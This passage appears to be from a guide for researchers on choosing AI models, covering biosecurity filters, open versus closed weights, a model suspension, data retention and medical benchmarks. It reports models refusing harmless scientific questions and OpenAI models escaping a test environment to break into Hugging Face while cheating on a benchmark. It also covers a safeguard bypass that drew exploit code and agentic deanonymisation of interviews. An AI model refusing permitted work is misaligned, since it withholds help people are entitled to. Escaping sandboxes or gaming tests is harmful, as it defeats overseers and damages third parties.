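Paying for a model doesn't exempt a researcher from the provider's filters on certain subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's own tests found Claude Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. A request for such help can look much like a request for help with ordinary research. For example, to make a live vaccine, scientists grow the pathogen it protects against, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying components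 of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Anthropic's main defence is a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests and answers. When it detects one, the service passes the request to a less capable model. The company sets the classifier to catch many requests that are probably harmless, because it considers missing a dangerous request much worse than inconveniencing a biologist.

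Such a filter mostly stops innocent people even when it is very accurate, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 99% of these but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks

0.99 × 100 = 99 dangerous requests

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless requests

So about 99% of the people the filter stops have done nothing wrong. Unless the provider can train a better classifier, loosening the filter to stop fewer of them will also let through more dangerous requests.

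Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked. In August, an improved classifier cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, which mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals access to several models with looser filters. This is a sensible compromise, although it lets a company decide who qualifies as a biologist.

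Filters can also damage research outside the laboratory. Suppose 500 of the political scientist's speeches are about pandemics or laboratory safety, and a filter blocks 200 of them. Her figures for climate policy would hardly change. But a colleague using the same labels to study how parties talk about pandemics would lose 40% of the material, and the missing speeches wouldn't be random. If the service instead sends the blocked speeches to a weaker model, the data will mix labels from two models. Researchers should record every refusal and every switch of model.

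### A question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused

In September Bede Constantinides, who works on microbial genomics, and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models the same question. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports the results. Quick wanted to know why a method for finding infections in patient samples works best in very salty water. Most of the DNA in such a sample is human, so the laboratory adds saponin, a soap-like substance, to burst the human cells, and an enzyme to destroy the DNA that spills out. The microbes that remain are easier to sequence.

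Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and so did all four open-weight models. Quick graded the answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | maximum | 75% | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | 75% | $2.15 |
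| Kimi K3 | high | 75% | $0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 70% | $0.30 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro (open-weight) | high | 70% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 60% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | refused | $0.02 |

The test had one question and one grader, who had also written the question, and each set-up ran once. DeepSeek's grade rose by 25 points between the two effort settings, so a ten-point difference between models could easily be chance. No open-weight model beat Opus 5 at the setting all the models shared. The table is poor evidence about which model knows the most biology, and Constantinides presents it as a single example.

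Even a single case like this is good evidence that a leading proprietary model can refuse a harmless question that a specialist needs answered. Constantinides also reports that, in a single week, Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Researchers cannot plan around a rule that seems to change from day to day, as they could if it were fixed.

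Security researchers also run into refusals. In July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). When Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyse the attack logs, commercial models refused because the material looked dangerous, so the company used open models on its own machines instead.

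Anthropic probably gains nothing by refusing the question about saponin if DeepSeek answers it for five cents. The filter can reduce danger only for requests that no freely available model handles well. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind on most measures, so that protection is temporary for any given ability, but several months may be long enough to prepare vaccines, tests or better screening. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for requests at the limit of what models can do, far beyond questions about soap and salt, and it weakens as open models catch up.

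### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest argument against open weights concerns the whole public, not just scientists. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer filter or monitor its use, or take it back. The downloaded copy is still trained to refuse some requests, but a skilled user can undo much of that with further training.

More than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter against restrictions on open weights. The letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that people who defend computer systems need models as good as the attackers', that many outsiders will find and fix flaws that one company would miss, and that thieves can steal closed models too.

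Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement the company published the same month. He agreed with much of the letter and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days, but Amodei fears that a biological attacker could act quickly with ordinary materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

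Nobody knows how large this asymmetry is. Evidence from computer security, where open tools have a good record, may not apply to biology. Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and to base decisions on the results. Testing is more useful than assuming an answer, but testers have to predict what people will manage to do with a model over many years, after modifying it in ways the testers may not have thought of.

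Companies on both sides of the dispute have money at stake. Axios notes that Nvidia, which supports open weights, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic earns its revenue from models that only it can run. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and both signed the letter. A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

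Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, comes from the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. Biologists can still use the model to study bacteria or human genes, and nobody has to vet them first. Excluding the material protects better than training the model to refuse, because the model never learned it.

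Leaving human viruses out of the training data gives only partial protection. Many virus genomes are in public databases, so someone with enough skill and computing power could train the model on them afterwards. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to honest researchers, because a virologist who studies human infections gets little from a model trained without human viruses. Leaving data out works best when the dangerous part of a subject is easy to separate from the rest. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which may make open releases safer.

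### Releasing a model and using one

All of this bears much more on whether a developer should publish weights than on whether a scientist should use weights that are already public. If the political scientist downloads Qwen3.8-27B to label speeches, she doesn't make it any easier for someone else to misuse the model, because anyone can download it whether she uses it or GPT.

Her use of an open model in one paper does very little to encourage the next release, although companies like to point to downloads and citations, and a developer might stop publishing models if nobody used them. Someone who pays for a proprietary model also helps to fund the next and more capable one, so worries about encouragement apply to open and proprietary models alike.

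If she publishes a model herself, she becomes a developer, with the same duty to think about misuse before she uploads anything, since she can't take the weights back either. She may have trained a downloaded model on sensitive material, or removed its refusals for a legitimate study, and want to share the new weights so that colleagues can check her results. Her duty to let others check her claims then conflicts with her duty not to spread something dangerous. She could give the weights only to colleagues who apply, as scientists do with restricted medical data, or let them run tests on her own server. A model that sorts parliamentary speeches doesn't raise this concern, and she should publish it.

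### How Claude Fable 5 disappeared for nineteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. Three days later, it received a US government order that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

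Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the tests on other models, weaker models such as the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the government's concern and argued that one narrow flaw should not be enough to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to present the flaw as minor.

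On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

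The suspension probably did little direct harm to science. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, too short a time for many studies to depend on it, and researchers could fall back on older models. A similar order against a model that thousands of laboratories had used for a year would be much more disruptive. Providers usually give months of notice before retiring a model, but in June customers had none, and for more than two weeks they didn't know whether the model would come back.

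Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig call the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular AI model. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the controls also covered foreigners inside the United States, because the law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. This is a particular concern for universities, because many laboratories have foreign students and postdocs. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American professor might have kept the model while half of her research group lost it.

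The service had also changed slightly when it returned in July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and warned that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8. A team that began testing Fable 5's programming in June and finished in July would have tested two different systems under the same name.

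### Restrictions on open weights

Governments can restrict open-weight models too. Fortune (2026) reported that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House considered limiting the use of Chinese models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged it not to. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect stop American companies from using their models without a licence, or the Treasury could impose sanctions.

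*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that neither had happened by October. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Officials have instead turned to narrower measures, such as limits on what government bodies may buy. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a White House plan for voluntary review of advanced models would exempt lower-cost open ones.

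The Next Web points out that Anthropic's complaint in June resembles the argument the letter's signatories made in July. Restricting one model takes it away from people who obey the law, while others find the same ability elsewhere. Amodei makes a similar point about a ban on Chinese open weights, arguing that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

A ban would still work differently from the June order. Open weights can't protect a researcher from the law where she lives, but they stop one government from ending everyone's access at once. The political scientist's copy of Qwen would still run, but her university would probably tell her to stop using it, and American hosts would have to drop the model. A colleague in Brazil or France could still re-run her study with the same weights. In June, nobody outside Anthropic could run Fable 5 in any country.

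She can prepare for either event by testing a second model in advance, preferably one from a different developer and country. Her 400 validation speeches total about 480,000 tokens with the instruction included, so running them through Kimi K3 would cost about $1.50. If her first model becomes unavailable, she will already know how many errors the replacement makes on those speeches.

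## Confidential data: what was promised and where the data go

The political scientist can send the speeches she studies to any company, because politicians made them in public. A psychiatrist studying why patients stop taking their antidepressants does not have that freedom, because her 20,000 clinical notes contain things that patients told a doctor and may not have told their families. Before she compares models, she has to know who else would see the notes.

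### What people agreed to

Someone who gives a research interview usually signs a form about what will happen to it. If the form promises that only the research team will read the transcript, a researcher who pastes it into ChatGPT breaks that promise, even if nobody at OpenAI reads it. She could have asked on the form for permission to process the interview with a company's software under a contract that forbids other uses, and many people would probably agree to that, but she can't add it after they have signed.

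Patients often haven't signed anything about the particular study that uses their records. An ethics board may let researchers use old records without asking each patient if they meet certain conditions, and a hospital or data archive may add its own. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) notes that data use agreements and institutional policy often bar researchers from sending clinical notes to hosted models. These conditions protect other people, so the psychiatrist can't drop one just because a better model has come out.

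Confidentiality can also conflict with the duty to let others check results. The political scientist can publish all 50,000 of her model's answers, but the psychiatrist would be publishing parts of patients' records if she released the passages her model based its labels on.

### Why removing names isn't enough

Suppose one of her notes describes a 61-year-old man who runs the only pharmacy on a small island. He stopped taking his antidepressant in March, two weeks after his brother drowned. HIPAA, the American law on health records, lets a hospital treat a record as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifiers and doesn't know that the rest could identify the patient. The 18 include names, dates more specific than a year and most places smaller than a state, so the island and the month have to go. The job and the drowning aren't on the list, and a local newspaper probably reported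 the drowning.

AI models have made it much cheaper to match such details with public information. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 people about how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 125 scientists among them. One model picked out the 24 interviews that discussed a specific publication. Another searched the web for publications that fitted each interview and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the seven matches with very high ratings by hand and accepted six. Some of the matches were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

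Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills. Li suggested that Anthropic take the interviews down and ask for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That may fairly describe the consent form, which Anthropic hasn't published in full. But in the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had told people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

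*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. To test defences, it also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. It masked the names in a sample of interviews that models could identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of these interviews. The test probably overstates the danger to an ordinary patient, because everyone in it had a public web page. But two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five strongest attackers, so no company can stop people from using models this way.

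Patients can also be identified from medical records. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) cites a study of Washington State hospital records that listed the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses. The study matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records. But *Global healthcare fairness* found few public reports of anyone identifying patients from open health data, and cites a review in which attempts rarely succeeded when the data met modern standards. That evidence is from 2022 or earlier, before anyone could run Li's search for 50 cents.

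### One note in six places

The psychiatrist could have a model read the pharmacist's note in any of these ways:

| Where the note goes | Who outside the hospital may read it | How long others keep it | Can others train on it? | Can a court reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat account | Authorised company staff | Until she deletes it and up to 30 days more (ChatGPT); 30 days or five years (Claude) | Depends on her settings | Yes, through the company |
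| API on standard terms | Company reviewers, mainly if software flags it | Usually up to 30 days | Not unless she opts in | Yes, while the company has it |
| API with zero retention | Normally nobody | Not after the answer, with exceptions | Not unless she opts in | Usually there is nothing to hand over |
| Proprietary model in the hospital's cloud | The cloud company's or the developer's reviewers, depending on the service | Depends on the service and model | Normally not | Yes, through the hospital or whichever company has it |
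| Open-weight model on the hospital's server | Nobody, unless someone breaks in | Nobody else has it | No | Yes, through the hospital |
| Open-weight model at an outside host | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Yes, while the host has it |

### Chat accounts and ordinary API access

A consumer account is the worst place for the note. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lets users choose whether to allow training. The company keeps new chats for five years if they allow it and for 30 days if they don't. OpenAI's users can also switch training off, but the psychiatrist would still have given the note to a company that has no agreement with her hospital.

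Users may also find it hard to learn what happened to their text. Strasser recounts a *New York Times* report about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who wondered whether his sessions with Codex had contributed to OpenAI's solution of a major problem. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from such use had helped improve its models, but later said this was impossible in his case.

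API terms are stricter. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, and normally keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit. Both companies make exceptions for legal duties and suspected misuse.

Extra features can extend these periods. Someone with 20,000 notes would probably upload them in one batch, which is cheaper than sending them one by one. OpenAI keeps the data from the batch until the customer deletes it. Even if the psychiatrist chose the right service, every note could stay on OpenAI's computers for years because she forgot to delete a file.

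### Contracts with no retention

Under a zero-retention contract, the company processes the note, returns the answer and stores neither. Institutions usually have to apply for this kind of contract. OpenAI requires approval, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation.

Zero data retention has exceptions at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI may keep an encrypted form of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to process repeated text faster. It can also withdraw zero retention from a specific model for a specific customer after giving written notice. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep text for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. A psychiatric note about an overdose could conceivably trigger these systems.

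Anthropic doesn't normally offer zero retention for its most capable models. *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2, and the company keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. It argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of variations of a forbidden question. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default. If software flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

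OpenAI took the opposite position in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of risk. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) treated this as another difference between the rivals, but the difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system with customer-controlled storage, and temporary zero retention for eligible customers until the system is ready.

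Monitoring, like the filters on biology questions, protects the public but also burdens researchers who pose no danger. The psychiatrist's questions about antidepressants are harmless, but Anthropic's rule depends on which model she uses, whatever she asks. If her data agreement requires zero retention and Anthropic doesn't make an exception, she can use Claude Opus 5.5 but not Fable 5.2. This somewhat weakens the accuracy objection, because the most accurate proprietary model may be one she isn't allowed to use.

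### A proprietary model in the hospital's cloud

Many hospitals already rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and can use a proprietary model through the same account. The hospital controls the account, but another company owns the machines and runs the model, even though people often describe this arrangement as keeping the data "inside" the institution.

Which company handles the note depends on the service's terms. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the note and keeps any text that Anthropic's rules require to be retained. On Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon, Anthropic processes it. Anthropic's agreement for American health records doesn't cover Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic is also the processor for Claude in Microsoft's cloud, even though the hospital's account is with Microsoft.

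The cloud company may monitor prompts too. Microsoft describes software that checks prompts and answers for signs of abuse when people use OpenAI's models on its Azure service. A psychiatrist who hears that a model is "in our cloud" should still ask who can review flagged text and how long they keep it.

### Open weights at the hospital or at a host

If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, no outside company has to receive the note. The hospital decides who can log in, what the server records and when to delete it. Strasser reports Fernando Pérez's argument that researchers who run open models themselves don't have to rely on companies' or regulators' promises about data security. A court can still order the hospital to produce its records, but a lawsuit against OpenAI wouldn't affect them.

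When an open-weight model runs on somebody else's server, the host receives the whole note, and the model's licence doesn't limit what the host may do with it. If the psychiatrist uses a service that routes requests to several hosts, she may not know which of them received the note. In *There is minimal downside to switching to open models* (Marble, 2026), a software practitioner calls these services "dodgier" on privacy than OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay offers no evidence about any host's practice and concedes that clients' worries may not match the facts. A host that signs a strict contract could protect the note better than an ordinary OpenAI account does.

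The host's country matters too. Security standards from NIH (2025), the American government's medical research agency, refer to rules meant to keep sensitive personal data from "countries of concern", which include China. Sending restricted American health data to Moonshot's own service could break these rules. An American hospital that runs downloaded Kimi weights on its own computers doesn't send Moonshot any data.

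### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A copyright lawsuit tested several of these promises. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023 and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep output that it would otherwise have deleted.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without a zero-retention contract. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) or API customers with zero retention.

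OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. After the two sides reached an agreement, the judge lifted the general duty to keep new logs on 9 October, effective 26 September. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep saving the output of certain accounts. In an update that month, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data, and that it wasn't giving the data to the newspaper or the court at that time.

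Suppose a researcher had sent interviews through OpenAI's ordinary API in June 2025, after telling participants that the company would delete them within 30 days. OpenAI would not have broken its contract by keeping them longer, because its terms made an exception for legal duties, but the researcher's statement to participants would have been false. She could have avoided this by including the exception in the consent form, though "unless a court orders otherwise" might have put some people off.

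The zero-retention contracts gave the most protection, since OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. OpenAI does store chats from university accounts on ChatGPT Edu, for as long as the university chooses, and these were safe only because the order did not cover them. Another judge could include them. A court could also order a company to start storing text that it now discards, even under a zero-retention contract.

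### Laws that allow outside processing

European and American privacy law both allow a hospital to use an outside company, under conditions. In the language of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. Article 28 requires a binding contract between them. The processor must:

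- act only on the hospital's documented instructions;
- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure;
- get permission before it brings in another processor;
- delete or return the data at the end, unless the law requires it to keep them.

A psychiatrist who uses her personal ChatGPT account has no such contract. Article 89 also requires safeguards for research. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) summarises these as including data minimisation and, where the research allows it, pseudonymisation. Minimisation means using no more data than the study needs, and pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes. If the hospital holds the key to those codes, the notes are still personal data for the hospital, and the law still applies.

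Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. The hospital usually needs either a decision by the European Commission that the country protects data adequately, or safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Storing the notes on a European server helps only if they are also processed in Europe. OpenAI can store and process text in Europe for customers who choose that region, but for those who choose Canada, Japan or the UK, it stores text there and may process it elsewhere. Using a local server avoids the transfer, though the hospital still needs a lawful reason to use the notes.

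Under HIPAA, a company that handles identifiable patient records for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them. OpenAI and Anthropic both sign such agreements, but these don't cover every feature. Anthropic's agreement excludes batch processing and uploaded files, and its API rejects requests that use either. OpenAI's excludes live web search. Neither company's consumer chat service is suitable for identifiable patient records.

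A business associate agreement doesn't require immediate deletion. Anthropic tells customers with health records that they don't need zero retention in addition to the agreement. This is correct under HIPAA, but a data owner may ask for more than HIPAA requires.

Universities can apply these laws by listing approved tools. Columbia University's *Attestation Language* permits patient information in approved tools that comply with HIPAA, including the university's own version of GPT. So confidentiality alone doesn't rule out proprietary models.

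### Data owners with stricter rules

MIMIC, a widely used collection of records from a Boston hospital, comes with tighter conditions. PhysioNet, the archive that distributes it, makes researchers sign an agreement even though the records no longer contain patients' names. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) banned sending the data to OpenAI's API but suggested using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, with human review switched off.

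The current rule, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), no longer recommends any company. It forbids sharing the records with third parties, including through APIs, and strongly recommends local models. It then tells people who use a cloud service to make sure that the service doesn't keep the text, train on it or let anyone review it. These instructions are hard to reconcile with the ban unless using a service that meets all three conditions doesn't count as sharing. PhysioNet also warns that even a "zero retention" service may fall short because of logging or caching, and tells researchers not to use a service they can't fully verify. Researchers would have to ask about OpenAI's 24-hour encrypted store, for example.

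The psychiatrist might also want genetic data from a restricted NIH collection. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats entering such data into a public AI tool as a breach of the access agreement. Researchers with approval may train their own generative models on the data, but the weights count as derived data. They may share the weights only with collaborators who also have approval, and must not keep them when the project closes. NIH said these limits would last until it issued further guidance, and in December 2025 it asked for comments on a broader policy for restricted data.

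The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) ask researchers not to give other people's personal data to external AI systems without consent and a clear purpose, though a footnote adds that the law may allow other grounds. They also ask institutions to provide local or cloud-based tools that they govern themselves, where possible and necessary. That allows a proprietary model under a good contract. The May 2026 edition also warns about tools that other people use. A participant in a video interview may be running an AI note-taker, which can send a transcript to a company that the researcher never chose.

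### When the local server is the weak point

The security of a hospital's own server depends on the people who run it. A research group may leave a machine without updates for a year, share one password, or copy the notes to a laptop that somebody then loses. OpenAI and Anthropic have far larger security teams than any psychiatry department, so a well-run outside service could easily be safer than a neglected local machine.

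Some data owners set a minimum security standard. According to COGR, an association of American research universities, institutions whose researchers use NIH's restricted genomic data have had to meet a much stricter standard since January 2025. The psychiatrist can't meet it just by buying a computer and not using ChatGPT on it.

A local model can also send data out through its tools. If she gives it web search, it may type "pharmacist brother drowned" into a search engine. The program she uses to run the model may save every prompt in a log that the hospital then backs up elsewhere. Even a server that leaks nothing doesn't protect the pharmacist from curious staff. On a small island, he may worry more about a neighbour who works in the hospital's records office than about an engineer in California.

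### Models that remember patients

Using a downloaded model to label a note doesn't change the model's weights, so the note doesn't become part of the model. If the psychiatrist fine-tunes the model on 20,000 notes, the weights do change, and the model may memorise some of the text. Someone who already knows the start of a patient's history could then type it in and see whether the model produces the rest.

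A model that correctly continues a patient's record hasn't necessarily memorised it. The model might predict insulin for someone with diabetes because doctors often prescribe it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) and *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) develop tests to distinguish recall from medical knowledge. Suppose a model, given the start of a patient's record, assigns hepatitis C a probability of 70%. If the probability is 65% for similar patients whose records weren't in the training data, the model is mostly using general patterns, but if it is 2%, the model has probably memorised something about this patient.

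An average can hide the risk to individual patients. If the model has memorised sensitive facts about ten of the 20,000 patients, the overall rate is only 0.05%, but those ten people's privacy is still at risk. An audit therefore has to assess the risk for each patient separately.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) found that a model trained on identifiable notes could reveal medically meaningful facts about patients. The study tested only one family of models on one collection of notes, with identifiers left in, so it can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Removing identifiers before training should reduce the risk, but the software that does this misses some of them and works less well for some demographic groups.

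If the psychiatrist published her fine-tuned weights so that others could check her results, anyone could query the model about her patients. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive, and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original records. She could also use the public model as it is or fine-tune it on invented notes, and then publish everything except her patients' notes.

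## Choosing a model for patient records and interviews

Suppose the psychiatrist's hospital lets her label her 20,000 notes with either an open-weight model on its own server or a proprietary model under a contract that forbids the company from keeping the text. She would rather keep the notes in the building, but not if the local model misreads too many of them. Since 2025, several medical teams have tested both kinds of model on the same material. The two usually performed similarly when they only had to find facts in a report, but their performance often differed more when they had to work out a diagnosis.

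### Finding facts in reports

Radiologists in Heidelberg wanted to turn written reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, into a table for research. Each report followed a template with 14 fields, such as the amount of clot and signs of strain on the heart. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from the reports of 2,923 patients, then ran 18 open-weight models on a workstation and four versions of GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. They scored each model by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a model fills in wrong values or misses right ones.

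The best open-weight model, Falcon3-10b, and the proprietary GPT-4.1-mini both scored 0.98. Eight radiologists who did the same task scored 0.92 and needed a combined 33 hours or so. The worst open-weight model scored 0.65, and Falcon3-10b, with 10 billion parameters, beat a Llama model with 70 billion. A hospital therefore can't assume that every open-weight model is good enough, or that it needs the largest one it can run.

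The most accurate method used a simple program with fixed rules to fill in every field it recognised, and a language model for the rest. It got 99.8% of the fields right. That figure may be slightly high, because the team treated the program's entries as correct, although a check of 400 found no errors. Fink and colleagues stress the time saved, but the method also helps with confidentiality. Only 420 of the 2,923 reports contained a field that the program couldn't handle, so a hospital using a proprietary model could avoid sending the other 2,503 to the model's provider.

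*Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* (Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in Cologne in which models had to find eleven facts, such as tumour stage, in 579 German pathology reports on prostate cancer. The team also tested English translations.

| Model | English | German | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (proprietary) | 98% | 97% | OpenAI's servers |
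| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 97% | 97% | Four data-centre processors |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 91% | 83% | One data-centre processor |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 59% | 65% | Four data-centre processors |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, at 4 bits per weight | 78% | 67% | A laptop |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, at 4 bits per weight | 73% | 60% | A laptop |

Each laptop score is the best result from several wordings of the instruction. Choosing an open-weight model over GPT-4 lowered the score by one point at most, but moving the smaller Llama 3 from a server to a laptop lowered it by about twenty. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and small models have improved a lot since. A hospital should still test the compressed version it will run, because published scores may come from the full version.

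The models also differed in how often they made things up. The team gave them ten reports on patients without cancer, where the right answer to every question was "Not mentioned". GPT-4 invented nothing, the larger Llama 3 invented something in 2% of its answers, and the smaller one did so in 6%.

Both teams favoured local models, with conditions. Grothey and colleagues preferred them because they cost nothing per report and keep the text in the hospital, but judged the laptop versions not yet good enough. Fink and colleagues considered a local model viable for hospitals that prioritise control of their data and can pay for the hardware. They used a processor with 48 gigabytes of memory and estimated that processors of this class cost between several thousand dollars and the low tens of thousands.

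The Cologne study is much easier for others to check than the Heidelberg one. The Cologne team published its reports, fully anonymised, in both languages, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the Llama tests exactly. The Heidelberg team recorded which dated snapshots of GPT-4 it used, but the hospital can't release its reports, so outsiders don't have the data they would need to repeat the tests.

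Better instructions can also reduce a proprietary model's lead. *Influence of structured output constraints*, a 2026 study of how models choose the right scan for a patient, found that GPT-5-Thinking was the most accurate with plain instructions, but that the gap narrowed when the instructions specified the answer's format.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, March 2025) reported that an open-weight model had caught up with GPT-4. The study used 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes the patient's history first and the diagnosis later. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 49 cases, and GPT-4 did so for 45.

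A difference of four cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), and the team acknowledges that the sample was too small to detect modest differences. GPT-4's answers came from an earlier study, in which the two doctors grading them agreed on only 66% of the scores. Memorized training data probably doesn't explain Llama's result, because it also got 16 of 22 cases right that the journal published after its training data ended. The team concluded that hospitals may be able to run strong models locally without giving up privacy.

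Llama's lead over GPT-4 soon stopped mattering because proprietary models improved quickly. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) tested models on 377 cases from the same series and counted how often the right diagnosis was among a model's first ten suggestions. OpenAI's o3 scored 84%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78%, and the same Llama model 58%. Llama had scored 70% in March, so the cases must have been harder or the grading stricter. The grader was a language model, GPT-4.1, which had agreed with doctors 86% of the time in a separate check. But the 26-point gap between o3 and Llama on the same cases is too wide for grading errors to explain.

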